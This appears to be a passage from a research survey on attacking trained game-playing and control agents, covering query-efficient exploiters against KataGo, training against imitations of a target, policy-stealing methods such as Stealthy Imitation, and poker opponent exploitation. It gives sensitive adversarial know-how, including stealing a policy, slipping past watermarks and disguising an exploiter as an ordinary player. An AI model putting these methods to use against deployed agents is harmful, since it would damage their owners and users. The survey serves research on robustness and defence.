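If the cyclic exploiter made 100 moves per game and used 300 evaluations for each move, its training run of 1.01 million games involved about 30 billion evaluations, on top of the roughly 100 million replies it saw on the board. At the price of the image-screening service that Ilyas and colleagues cite, 30 billion queries would cost about $73 million. The researchers paid only for computing, because they ran the target on their own machines.

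Even after training, the exploiter needs a copy of the target's network, or of a similar one, because it runs the same search in every real match.

Hiding the network's probabilities would not stop this attack, because A-MCTS-S only uses moves drawn from them, but the exploiter would need more queries. An exploiter that has stored the probabilities for a position can draw as many moves from them as it wants. If the owner returns only a single move, the exploiter has to send the position again each time its search passes through it. If a typical line of play contains five turns by the target, 600 visits would take around 3,000 queries instead of 300 to 600. The attack depends much more on being able to choose which positions to send than on seeing the probabilities.

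### When an exact model of the target helps

Wang and colleagues compared the two variants against the same targets, which shows how much an exact model of the target helps. The passing exploiter used 200 visits per move. With the approximate model of A-MCTS-S, it won all 160 games against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% of games when KataGo used 8 visits. With the exact model of A-MCTS-R, it won 87.8% when KataGo used 8 visits, but only 8% when KataGo used 16.

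The exact model also takes more computing, so the researchers tried giving the approximate version more visits of its own against the 8-visit target. The extra visits didn't help, because the exploiter needed better information about the target.

A plausible explanation is that KataGo with 8 visits still passes too early in some positions, but not always in those where its network alone would. An exploiter that plans with the network alone can therefore steer towards positions where KataGo doesn't pass, while an exact model lets it find the positions where KataGo does. With 16 visits, KataGo avoids the mistake in nearly all positions, so even an exact model finds few to exploit.

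The cyclic exploiter depended less on the exact model as it trained more. An earlier version, trained only against targets with up to 256 visits, won all of its games with the exact model and did worse with an approximate one. By the end of training, A-MCTS-R brought no improvement against targets with up to 128 visits. The approximate version already lost very few games against those targets, so the comparison can't show that exact knowledge had lost its value.

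Other evidence suggests that the exploiter had learned to set traps that search doesn't easily reveal. Wang and colleagues took 25 games that the earlier version had won against a target with 1,600 visits, and 25 that the final version had won against a target with 10 million. In each game they found the target's last chance to save itself and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier version and 8.4 for the final one. If a trap is too deep for the target's search to find, the target falls into it much as its network alone would, so a model without search predicts the target's moves well enough.

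An exact model did help against a target with a million visits. The approximate version lost 9 of 50 games, and an expert player on the team found that in 5 of these it had lost from a winning position. The researchers replayed those five positions using A-MCTS-R, with different amounts of search for the simulated target. The exploiter found the right move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have risen from 82% to 92%. Simulating the target with 100 visits adds around 60,000 visits per move, which is small compared with the million that the target itself uses.

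So an attacker can partly make up for an inexact model by training for longer against the real target. Exact knowledge helps most when the exploit works only in a few positions and the target's search is just strong enough to change its choice there. An owner who published a network but kept its search settings secret might therefore have stopped the passing exploiter. Secrecy would have helped much less against the cyclic exploiter, which trained at many levels of search and planned as if the target didn't search.

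Every version of the exploiter planned its moves with KataGo's network, even when it used the approximate model. So these experiments don't show how many live games against KataGo an exploiter would need if it could never run the network.

### Learning more from each game

In Gleave and colleagues' method, the exploiter learns about the target only through its own rewards. Wu and colleagues kept PPO but also trained two other networks on the same games. One predicts the target's action from what the target observes. The other predicts the target's next observation from both players' current actions. Together they let the exploiter estimate how the target would have reacted to a different action.

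The exploiter's training objective then gains an extra term:

λ · ( |â − a| − |ô − o| )

Here a and o are the target's actual next action and observation, and â and ô are the predictions of them had the exploiter acted differently. The term rewards the exploiter for causing a large change in the target's behaviour with only a small change in what the target sees. The weight λ varies from moment to moment with how much the target's action depends on the exploiter, as estimated by the predicting network.

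In the blocking game, this exploiter reached a 50% win rate after about 11 million timesteps, compared with 20 million for Gleave and colleagues' method. On the earlier assumptions, that is 22,000 games instead of 40,000. In the table-tennis game Pong, it took 1.0 million timesteps instead of 1.3 million. Its final win rates were also higher on average, at about 60% compared with 50% in the blocking game and 100% compared with 90% in Pong.

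The saving in the blocking game is probably smaller than it looks. The older method levelled off just above 50% in these runs, so the comparison measures how long it took to nearly reach that level. In Pong, where both methods did well, the saving was 23%.

The timing of the extra term was essential. When Wu and colleagues held λ constant, the win rate in the blocking game fell back to about 50%, and when they set λ from random importance scores, the win rate was about 40%. Three ways of calculating the target's dependence on the exploiter all gave win rates of around 60%.

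The method also requires more access. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the target's actions and everything the target observes, and they argue that this is realistic because both players share one environment. That is true of Pong, where both players see the paddles and the ball. But in the blocking game, each robot also senses the speed of its own joints and the forces on them, while its opponent gets only the joints' positions. Wu and colleagues accept that the attack becomes harder if the attacker has to guess the missing information. Some of the saving in timesteps may therefore come from the extra information in each timestep.

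White-box access has produced a larger reduction in training. In Casper and colleagues' football experiments, exploiters that received the target's internal activations needed only a tenth as many timesteps as black-box exploiters. The two results come from different games and use different measures of success, so their ratios are only roughly comparable.

### Practising in a learned environment

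An attacker can also reduce how much real play it needs by learning to simulate it. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this to attack agents that act on images. Its attacker slightly changes the pixels of each image before the image reaches the target, rather than playing against the target as an opponent. But the paper counts steps in the environment separately from queries to the target, and that distinction matters for exploiters too.

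The attack trains a world model to predict the next image and reward from earlier images and actions. A second network estimates the target's future reward under attack. A generator learns to alter images so that this estimate falls, and feedback from another network trains it to keep the altered images looking normal.

After each real step, the world model generates four imagined ones. The attacker still has to send the altered version of each imagined image to the target to find out what the target would do. Training on simulated robots took 160,000 real steps and 640,000 imagined ones, for 800,000 queries to the target. The two earlier methods that Huang and colleagues compared it with each used about 4 million steps and 4 million queries. In three Atari games, their attack used 80,000 real steps and 400,000 queries, compared with 2 million of each.

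To see what the world model contributed, the researchers trained the attack without it. The number of real steps on the robot tasks rose from 160,000 to 800,000, while the number of queries to the target stayed at 800,000. The attack was about as strong as before. The world model therefore reduced the real steps needed for training, but not the queries to the target. The fivefold reduction in target queries must have come from the rest of the method or from the choice of training length. Huang and colleagues fixed each method's training length in advance and did not measure how few queries each needed to reach the same result. They also had to adapt the two older methods, which other researchers had designed for agents that receive a short list of numbers rather than an image.

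One of these older methods, PA-AD, has white-box access, and it did more damage than the new attack in the Atari games. In Pong, it reduced the target's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible, while the new attack reduced it to 3. The new attack was stronger on every robot task. In Cheetah Run, a running task, it cut the target's reward from 859 to less than 2, while PA-AD cut it to 147. Reading the target's weights therefore did not guarantee a better attack, even with five times as many queries.

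Training a generator with few queries can also save queries during the attack, because the trained generator needs none. SimBA, which searches for a harmful change to each image separately, used 400 queries per attack step. After 2,000 steps, it would have used as many queries as the generator did in all of its training.

An exploiter on a game server would not get the same reduction in real steps. Huang and colleagues can use imagined situations only because their target responds to any image they send, which is gray-box access. Without that access, an exploiter could practise in imagined games only with a model that also predicts the target's moves, which would be an imitation of the target.

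Wang and colleagues propose something similar for Go. They suggest training a network to predict the moves KataGo makes against the exploiter, then using it in the exploiter's search. This would take no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S and should better predict a target that uses search. In their version, the predicting network starts as a copy of KataGo's, which requires access to the weights. Starting from random weights instead would require only black-box access, but they expect the network would then need to train on a very large number of the target's moves.

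## Experiments in which the exploiter trains against an imitation of the target

An attacker with a good imitation of the target can practise against it indefinitely, and the target's owner can't charge for those games, limit them or watch them. To build the imitation, the attacker collects examples of what the target does in different situations and trains a network to do the same. The attacker then trains an exploiter against that network and tries the exploiter on the target.

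The imitation supplies only the target's moves. To turn them into complete games, the attacker also needs the rules or a simulator, which are easy to get for Go and hard to get for city traffic.

The imitation can be trained on records of the target's play against others, which use no queries, or on the target's responses to the exploiter's own queries, which count against the query budget.

### Two ways to copy a policy

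Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. Each example pairs a situation with the action the target took, and training adjusts the imitation's weights until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. This method needs only examples, but the imitation's errors can build up when it plays a whole game. If a copy of a driving agent steers slightly too wide, it ends up nearer the kerb than the original ever was. It has no examples of what to do there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger.

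Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. The discriminator receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability D that the target chose the action. The imitator learns by reinforcement, and its reward grows as the discriminator mistakes its actions for the target's. In the version that Casper uses, the reward is

ln(D / (1 − D))

The imitator receives a reward of about 1.39 for an action that the discriminator attributes to the target with 80% probability, 0 at 50%, and −1.39 at 20%. The discriminator also keeps learning, so the imitator has to remove the obvious differences between its behavior and the target's, then the subtler ones.

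GAIL imitators usually play their own games, which lets them learn to recover from their mistakes. Casper assumed that the attacker had only records of the target's games, so his imitators practised in positions that the target had reached. To keep them from drifting into strange positions later, he weighted the imitation reward at 75% and the target's own reward from the recorded game at 25%. To help stop the imitators from simply repeating the target's most common actions, he also trained the discriminator only on examples it had got wrong.

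### Practising football against a copy

Casper knew of no earlier work that focused mainly on reducing the number of queries an exploiter makes. In the football simulator he used, an agent controls one of eleven players at a time and chooses among 19 actions. He trained two targets for 20 million timesteps each, first against a simple rule-based program and then against a neural network that other researchers had trained.

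A separate imitator then learned from 3 million timesteps of each target's play, equal to 1,000 five-minute matches or 83 hours of recordings. After training, each imitator's most likely action matched its target's 67% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random choice among 19 actions.

Casper trained the exploiters for 10 million timesteps against the imitators, then for another 5 million against the real targets, where they did well from the start. Baseline exploiters trained against the targets for all 15 million timesteps and ended up outscoring them by 11.9 and 10.8 goals per match.

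| Exploiter | Timesteps against the target | Matches | Live playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the target | 15 million | 5,000 | 17 days |
| Trained on the imitation, then tuned on the target | 5 million | about 1,670 | 5.8 days |
| Trained only on the imitation | None | None | None |

An attacker who also had to play or pay for the 1,000 recorded matches would need about 2,670 matches in total, or a little over nine days of play.

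It is hard to tell how much of this saving is real. Casper reports the transfer only as training reward curves, without final scores for the tuned exploiters, and compares their 5 million timesteps on the target with the baseline's first 5 million. The experiment therefore shows that practice on an imitation gives an exploiter a head start, but not that the tuned exploiters became as good as ones trained only on the target.

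Each condition had only two runs, because every agent took days to train. The targets were also weak, beating untrained agents by only about three goals per match. The baseline exploiters did about as well against each other's targets as against their own, which suggests that they had simply learned to play decent football. Casper acknowledges that practice against any opponent might have helped as much as practice against an imitation. Training an exploiter against an unrelated agent for the first 10 million timesteps would have tested this, but he did not do so.

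He also trained exploiters directly on the target for 5 million timesteps, giving them at every step the imitation's prediction of the target's action and an estimate of the future reward the target predicted for itself. For some of these exploiters, the estimates came from a new algorithm, BAQE, which infers from records how much future reward the target predicts for each possible action.

The BAQE imitators were poor copies, matching the target's most likely action only 36% and 27% of the time. Exploiters that used them still seemed to learn somewhat faster than the baseline. Exploiters advised by the more accurate GAIL imitators did not clearly do so. Estimating when the target is doing badly may help an exploiter more than accurately predicting the target's next action. But the runs varied a lot, and Casper concludes that the benefit of such advice may be limited.

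Even an attacker who practises offline eventually has to face the target, and the owner may notice odd behaviour. Casper therefore trained other exploiters, with unlimited access to the target, both to win and to act like an ordinary player, but they did neither well. He attributes this to the measure he used to compare an exploiter with the ordinary player, which could exceed 10²⁵ when the exploiter took an action that the ordinary player almost never took.

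### Why a poor copy may be good enough

By the surrogate error bound, an exploiter's win rates against the imitation and the target differ by at most H × e, where H is the number of moves and e is the largest distance between the two policies. If the target and the imitation always played their most likely action, 67% agreement would mean that they differed on a third of their moves, or about 1,000 times over the 3,000 timesteps of a match. An average of one difference per match is already enough to make the bound useless, because it then allows the win rates to differ by 100 percentage points. To keep them within 20 percentage points of each other, e would have to be below 0.00007, which is about one different action in every five matches.

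So the accuracy of the imitation can't explain why the exploiters also worked against the target. One possible reason is that most differences between the imitation and the target don't matter. The football agents act ten times a second, and starting a sprint a tenth of a second late seldom changes who scores. The imitation may also share a weakness with the target, for example if both leave the same part of the pitch undefended. Or the exploiters may have learned skills that work against any weak team.

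Casper's results fit the last explanation best, since his exploiters also did well against a target they had never encountered. That would help little against a strong agent. An attacker who wants to beat KataGo must find a flaw specific to it or to similar programs, and the imitation must reproduce that flaw.

### How much a few records reveal

An attack in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) needed far fewer records, although in a much simpler task. The targets played Cart-Pole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright for up to 500 timesteps by pushing a cart left or right. The attacker alters what the target observes rather than playing against it, so the results are better evidence about the quality of the imitation than about exploiters.

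The attacker watched the target for 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 timesteps, which is two, five or ten full-length episodes, and saw its rewards. The imitation first learned both to rate the recorded actions above the alternatives by a fixed margin and to predict future reward. It then trained for 100,000 timesteps in the attacker's own copy of the environment.

Behzadan and Hsu looked for tiny changes to the input that made the imitation choose a different action. An attacker can compute these changes directly because it has the imitation's weights. Behzadan and Hsu then gave the same altered inputs to the real target. The table gives the average number of timesteps per 500-step episode in which the target also changed its action.

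| Target's training algorithm | 5,000 records | 2,500 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With a fifth as many records, the number of successful transfers fell by a factor of 53 for the DQN target but only 2.3 for the PPO target. An owner who released 1,000 timesteps of play would have revealed very little about the DQN agent but a lot about the PPO agent.

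The success of another attack in the same paper hardly depended on the number of records. The attacker trained a second policy to decide when to interfere, and each interference made the target take the action that the imitation rated worst. With 6 to 11 interferences per episode, every target lost at least 477 of its 500 points, even when the imitation had learned from only 1,000 records.

This result is less impressive than it looks, for three reasons. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every interference succeeded. In their algorithm as written, the target also acts while the second policy trains, so the attacker had contact with it beyond the records. And a few wrong pushes are enough to topple a pole, so even a rough copy of the target can probably identify a harmful push.

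### Copying a target by running it

An attacker who can start the target at any time can collect as many examples as its budget allows. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who runs the target in its normal environment and sees the states and actions, but doesn't see the action probabilities or know how the owner trained the target.

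Agents that learned with different algorithms behave differently, and Chen and colleagues use this to identify the algorithm. They trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 sequences of actions from each agent, and trained a classifier to name the algorithm from a sequence. In Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Each sequence was 200 actions long, or one episode in their version of the game. For this step, the attacker therefore has to train 250 agents of its own but observe only one episode of the target's play.

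The attacker then runs GAIL with an imitator that uses the same algorithm as the target. In Cart-Pole, these copies had a good chance of earning as much reward as the target, while copies that used the wrong algorithm rarely did.

The copies also behaved much like the target. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 actions each from the copy and the target in the same state, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero for identical behaviour. For a PPO target, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. A new agent trained with the same algorithm, but without imitating the target, behaved quite differently. At least in this game, imitation therefore captured much of the target's behaviour that training a similar agent did not.

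A divergence of 0.05 still leaves room for error. Under the paper's formula, two policies that push left 50% and 71% of the time have a divergence slightly below 0.05. Their total variation distance is 0.21, which is too large for the surrogate error bound to guarantee anything over 200 moves. Some copies behaved similarly to the target but earned less. The researchers repeated the imitation until a copy did well enough, which usually took a couple of rounds.

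Chen and colleagues say that imitating an agent takes about as many resources as training one from scratch, but they don't count how many of the target's actions the imitation uses. Their results show that an attacker can copy an agent closely in a simple game, but not whether it can do so with few queries.

### Copying a target without its environment

An attacker who queries a controller over a network may have less information. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) consider an attacker who can send the target any list of numbers and see the action it returns, but who has no simulator or records and doesn't know what the numbers mean. One input might be a temperature around 300 and the next a valve position between 0 and 1, so random queries would mostly describe situations that never occur.

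The attack relies on a guess about trained agents: that they behave in complicated ways in familiar situations and more simply elsewhere, because training never shaped their behaviour there. If so, a copy will find the target hardest to imitate in the situations where the target normally operates. The attacker can use that difficulty as a guide, in a loop:

1. It draws queries from a bell curve for each input, starting with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and records the target's actions.
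2. It trains a copy on these examples by behavioural cloning.
3. It trains a discriminator to tell the copy's actions from the target's, and gives each query a weight r that is larger the more easily the discriminator recognises the target's action.
4. It moves the centre of each bell curve to the weighted average of the queries, Σrs / Σr, where s is the value of that input, and adjusts the width in the same way.

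For example, suppose the attacker has sent the values −1, 0 and 3 for one input, with weights 1, 1 and 4. The new centre is the weighted average, 11/6 or about 1.8, whereas the plain average is about 0.7. The attacker keeps the bell curves on which a freshly trained copy made the largest errors, and uses a reserved part of its query budget to train the final copy on them.

Zhuang and colleagues report that this method consistently produced better copies of the policies controlling three simulated walking and running robots than earlier methods that also start without data. They add that if the owner updates the policy without changing the situations it trains on, the attacker can reuse its estimate of the normal inputs, so a second theft may take fewer queries.

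The method was designed to produce a copy that performs as well as the original, and it concentrates its queries on the target's ordinary situations. This suits an exploiter poorly, because an exploiter looks for situations where the target goes wrong. But the method is also based on a guess that the target behaves simply in unfamiliar situations. If that is true, an attacker who can query those situations might need few examples to copy the target's behavior there. Nobody has tested this on the positions that exploiters create, which are legal and often carefully arranged, unlike random lists of numbers.

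Zhuang and colleagues also propose a defence in which the owner answers any query outside the valid range with a random action, rather than refusing, which would show the attacker where the range ends. Legitimate users are unaffected, and they report that the defence makes the attack much less effective. But it wouldn't affect an exploiter on a game server, because every position that arises there is valid.

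### Updating the imitation as the exploiter learns

Passive records show how the target plays against its usual opponents. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) instead trained their imitator on games between the target and the exploiter, so its examples came from situations the exploiter was creating at the time. At each step, the imitator predicts the target's next action, and the exploiter receives that prediction as an extra input.

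They tested this in the same four robot contests as Gleave and colleagues. Their exploiters used the training objective of a later method, which rewards an exploiter both for doing well and for making the target do badly. The difference between the last two columns of the table is therefore a reasonable estimate of what imitation added. In the last column, the imitator was also trained to make the exploiter's task harder, which helps early on, when the imitator has few examples to copy.

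| Contest | Gleave and colleagues' method | Later method without imitation | Same with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| Blocking game | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Four-legged sumo | 10% | 2% | 3% |

Training against an imitation of the target doubled the exploiter's share of wins in humanoid sumo, helped a little in the shoot-out and made no real difference in the other two games. In four-legged sumo, both of the newer kinds of exploiter mostly played for draws.

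Bui and colleagues also hid the target from the exploiters after training. In humanoid sumo, the exploiters without an imitator won at most 1% of their games, while the one in the table still won 66%. Its imitator could still see the whole situation, so the imitator's predictions gave the exploiter some information about the target's position and actions.

Imitating the target did not reduce the number of queries in these experiments. Each exploiter played the target for 35 million timesteps, which is 70,000 games if a game lasts 500 timesteps. The imitator learned from games the exploiter was already playing, so it needed no extra games. Bui and colleagues did not measure whether their exploiters could have reached the older methods' win rates in fewer games.

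They did prove a limit on how much worse an imitation gets when the exploiter changes. The shortfall in the imitation's training objective grows at most with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the final exploiter's policy has moved from the one the imitator trained with. If the divergence quadruples, the limit doubles. The limit also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a typical discount γ of 0.99, so it is far too loose to predict an actual error. It still supports retraining an imitation whenever the exploiter has changed a lot.

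### When imitation saves queries

Suppose that an exploiter would need N games if it trained only on the target. An attacker who uses an imitation needs R games' worth of examples, plus V live games for tuning and testing. If an example game costs the attacker a fraction c of what a live game costs, imitation is cheaper when

cR + V < N

In Casper's experiment, R was 1,000, V was about 1,670 and N was 5,000. If the tuned exploiters were as good as the baseline, the attack would have been cheaper even at c = 1, when records cost as much as live games. If anyone can download the agent's games, c is close to zero. If the agent plays only paying customers, the attacker has to pay for each example game, and imitation then moves much of the cost from training the exploiter to training the copy.

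R is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance, because the records have to cover the situations that the exploiter will create. Suppose an imitation needs 1,000 examples to learn what the target does in a certain kind of position. That takes 10,000 recorded games if the position comes up in one ordinary game out of ten, but ten million if it comes up in one out of 10,000. Ten million is about ten times as many games as the cyclic exploiter played in all its training against KataGo.

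An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how easily a copy can miss behaviour of this kind. Some owners watermark an agent by training it to take particular actions in artificial states that never occur in normal use, so that they can later recognise a stolen copy. The researchers watermarked several Cart-Pole agents, using five such states, and then copied them. The copies earned as much reward as the originals in the normal game but behaved quite differently in the watermark states. This makes it easier for a thief to avoid detection, but the copy would also lack any flaw that appears only in unusual positions. Poker researchers met a similar problem when they fitted models of a program to records of its games against itself.

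The exploiter may also learn to use flaws that only the imitation has, in which case more training against it can make the exploiter worse against the real target.

An attacker with some live access can deal with both problems by alternating between offline practice and live play. It trains an exploiter against the imitation, plays a few hundred games against the target, retrains the imitation with those games added to its examples, then repeats the cycle. The new examples come from the positions the exploiter is aiming for. Ten rounds of 200 games would take 2,000 live games, but it is unknown whether ten rounds would be enough. Bui and colleagues kept updating the imitation but played the target throughout. Casper practised offline but did not update the imitation once live play began.

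If an owner limits only live games, an exploiter can still use records of past games, and Casper argues that owners should restrict even recordings of harmless play. Behzadan and Hsu, and separately Chen and colleagues, suggest making the agent's actions more random so that it is harder to copy, though neither paper tests this. A company can keep its agent's games private if they are played on its own server, but anyone with a camera can record how a car on a public road responds to other drivers, including those who behave strangely on purpose.

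## Poker experiments that vary how much play is observed

Behzadan and Hsu's attacker saw at most ten episodes of pole-balancing. Poker researchers have varied the number of observed games much more widely, from 100 to a million, using a target whose weakness they could measure exactly.

In heads-up limit hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share five more, which the dealer turns up in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold, call, or raise by a fixed amount. If nobody folds, the player with the better cards wins the pot. Researchers measure winnings in millibets (thousandths of a bet) per game, where a game is one hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per game, and a strong player can hope to win about 50.

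### From 100 observed games to a million

The full game has about 10¹⁸ states, so Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, used a simplified version that treats similar cards as identical. This version has about 6 billion states, and a computer can find a best response in ten minutes. Their target resembled "Orange", a program that had played against human professionals. Orange learned in a version of poker that pays the winner 7% extra, so it is slightly too aggressive in the normal game. An exploiter with perfect knowledge of the target could win 28 millibets per game in the simplified version.

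Johanson and Bowling gave their exploiter only records of the target's games. For each situation in the records, they counted how often the target folded, called and raised, and used those frequencies as a model of its strategy. In situations missing from the records, the model always called.

A best response to such a model can lose badly if the model is wrong. The opposite extreme is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In a game like poker, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against anyone, and it takes no observations to compute, but it doesn't seek out a particular opponent's mistakes. The restricted Nash response, from earlier work by Johanson and others, lies between the two:

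1. Choose a number p between 0 and 1 to express how far to trust the model.
2. Define a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The exploiter doesn't know which applies.
3. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game and use the exploiter's half of it.

The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. At values in between, the exploiter takes advantage of the model's weaknesses but limits how much an opponent free to play any strategy could win from it.

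With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the exploiter win less against the real target and made the exploiter itself easier for others to beat. It would have done better to ignore the observed games and play an equilibrium strategy. Even with a million games, a high p increased the exploiter's winnings against the model but reduced them against the target, because the exploiter was using flaws that only the model had.

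The choice of games mattered as much as their number. A million games of the target playing against itself were useless for this method because the target avoids many situations in self-play. For those situations, the model had to fall back on its assumption that the target always calls. The method worked with a million games between the target and Probe, a program that calls or raises at random. Because Probe never folds, these games take the target into every situation it is willing to enter.

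### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

Using a single p means trusting every part of the model equally, although the records may contain thousands of examples of the target's opening move and none of its reply to a third raise on the last card. Johanson and Bowling's method, the data biased response, sets a separate p for each situation. Each time the opponent acts in the modified game, it follows the model with that situation's probability p and otherwise plays freely. In situations where the records show no action by the target, p is zero, so the exploiter prepares for the worst possible opponent there instead of relying on a guess.

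They tried four rules for setting p from the number of observations n, each with a maximum P that the attacker chooses:

- P after a single observation
- P after ten observations, and zero before that
- P × n/10, up to ten observations
- P × n/(n + 1)

With P = 0.9 and three observations, the four rules give 0.9, 0, 0.27 and about 0.68. Under the first rule, exploiters still did worse against the target as P rose. That rule never uses the "always calls" guess, so this decline must have come from estimating frequencies from too few examples. The other three rules avoided the problem even at P = 1.

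With the third rule, the exploiter never did worse than an equilibrium strategy, no matter how many games it had observed. The target's games against itself were also of some use, though less than its games against Probe. But with only 100 or 1,000 games, the exploiter won very little more than an equilibrium strategy would. A limit of 1,000 games would therefore have protected this target from nearly all of the loss, at least against an attacker with no other source of information.

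### What the observations cost

These records showed both players' cards in every game, which is more than most attackers could get. In live play, a player who folds doesn't show their cards, so an attacker can't see which hands the target folded.

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) built an exploiter for full limit hold'em that works without using the opponent's private cards. It models the opponent by starting from an equilibrium strategy and adjusting it to match the observed action frequencies. Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises with half of its hands in some situation, but the opponent raises with only 30%. The exploiter assumes that the opponent raises with its best 30%, so it removes the weakest hands from the modeled raising range until the frequencies match. It also adds five imaginary observations of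 equilibrium play in every situation, so that one or two real ones don't change the model much. If the opponent raises once in five real observations, the estimate is (0.5 × 5 + 1)/(5 + 5), or 35%.

An attacker that gathers its observations by playing also loses money to a competent target, so the target's owner has little need to charge for queries. Probe's style of play loses heavily to competent opponents. Johanson and Bowling don't report what Probe lost, but Ganzfried and Sandholm's equilibrium program won 582 millibets per hand from an opponent that always called and 791 from one that always raised. If Probe lost at a similar rate, it would lose between 582,000 and 791,000 bets over a million games. Even a perfect exploiter, winning 28 millibets per game, would need another 21 to 28 million games to win that back.

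An attacker can lose less while observing by playing an equilibrium strategy, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's exploiter did for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match. But equilibrium play seldom reaches some parts of the game. Against the opponent that always raised, and against a competition program called GUS2, the exploiter's win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began to exploit. In hand 1,006 against the constant raiser, it raised on the last round with almost worthless cards. It had rarely seen how this opponent responded to a series of raises at that stage, so its model still relied on equilibrium play, in which weak hands fold. The opponent raised again, and the exploiter lost a large pot. It did better after it had seen more such situations, so the earlier losses were due to missing observations.

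### Checking that an exploit works

The result of a single game varies with a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets, mostly because of the cards. Over n games, the average result has a standard error of 6,000/√n, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. Setting the margin equal to an edge of 10 millibets and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × 6,000 / 10)² ≈ 1.4 million games

At 100 games an hour, that would take about 19 months of continuous play. Even that may not be enough, because an exploiter with a true edge of exactly 10 millibets would pass this test only about half the time. It would need about 2.8 million games for an 80% chance of passing.

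The number of games needed to confirm an edge grows with the inverse square of its size, as in matching pennies. Confirming the full 28 millibets available against the Orange-like target takes about 176,000 games, while confirming an edge of 500 millibets takes about 550. A limit of a few thousand games would therefore stop an attacker from verifying a small exploit but not a large one.

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped, as Ganzfried and Sandholm did. An attacker on a live service can't ask for the same cards again, but it can estimate what its strategy would have earned with other private cards, given the same actions by the target. It could also use any exploit that looks profitable without testing it first, which makes sense if mistakes lose little.

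### Choosing among exploits prepared in advance

Ganzfried and Sandholm's exploiter did well after far fewer games than Johanson and Bowling's because its opponents were much weaker. Those opponents, GUS2, Dr. Sahbak and Tommybot, had done worst in recent poker competitions. Dr. Sahbak lost about as much to the equilibrium program as an opponent that folded every hand would. Over 3,000-hand matches, exploitation raised winnings from 636 to 807 millibets per hand against GUS2, from 665 to 1,156 against Dr. Sahbak, and from 552 to 1,054 against Tommybot. The higher figures include the first 1,000 hands, when the exploiter was still playing the equilibrium strategy. If it won its usual 552 millibets per hand from Tommybot during those hands, it won about 1,300 per hand in the rest of the match.

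An attacker can further reduce the number of observations it needs by preparing several exploits before it plays the target. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) computed data biased responses to 13 programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and let an agent choose among them during play. A complete model of an opponent in limit hold'em needs action probabilities for about 3 × 10¹⁴ situations, while an agent with four prepared strategies only has to estimate how much each would win.

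The average winnings of even four strategies are hard to estimate from ordinary results. With a standard deviation of 6,000 millibets per hand, the standard error over a 3,000-hand match is about 110 millibets, which is larger than many of the differences between strategies. Bard and colleagues therefore used each hand to update the estimates for all the strategies, including those the agent wasn't following, and counted what each would have won with other private cards. Their agent plays a mixture of the strategies, with weights that increase exponentially with estimated winnings. No weight falls below 2%, so the agent keeps learning about every strategy.

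The researchers chose the four strategies by adding, one at a time, whichever would increase winnings most against imitations of the 13 programs. The agent averaged 293 millibets per hand against those imitations, compared with 174 for an equilibrium strategy. An agent with all the prepared strategies except those aimed at the researchers' own earlier program did about equally well. This larger set won less than the smaller one, 660 millibets to 733, against only the four imitations for which the smaller set was designed. Extra strategies take the agent time to rule out, even when one of them may be useful.

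Bard and colleagues then tested the agent on a server against the programs from the 2011 competition, none of which had contributed to the prepared strategies. It averaged 317 millibets per hand in 3,000-hand matches, enough to have won the event, whose actual winner averaged 276. The field included some very weak programs, one of which lost more than 700 millibets per hand, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do against a target as strong as Orange.

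This reduction applies only to games against the new target. Each of the 13 earlier programs had supplied at least 8.4 million hands with all cards visible, for a total of more than 109 million. The competition made these records available, but an attacker's access to hand histories on commercial poker sites depends partly on the sites' rules. A prepared set of strategies also fails against any weakness that none of them exploits.

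### Agents that have practised on many opponents

Two agents from 2026 learn the whole process of adapting instead of choosing from a fixed list. Both use transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to adjust to an opponent's earlier actions during play, without further training.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tests an agent of the same name in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. The agent first learned to play an equilibrium strategy, then to predict opponents' actions, and finally to play best responses to those opponents. Its 50 practice opponents played equilibrium strategies that the researchers had distorted, for example to call or raise too often. The agent played about 5 million hands in practice. Because the researchers knew each opponent's strategy, they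 could calculate the best response exactly.

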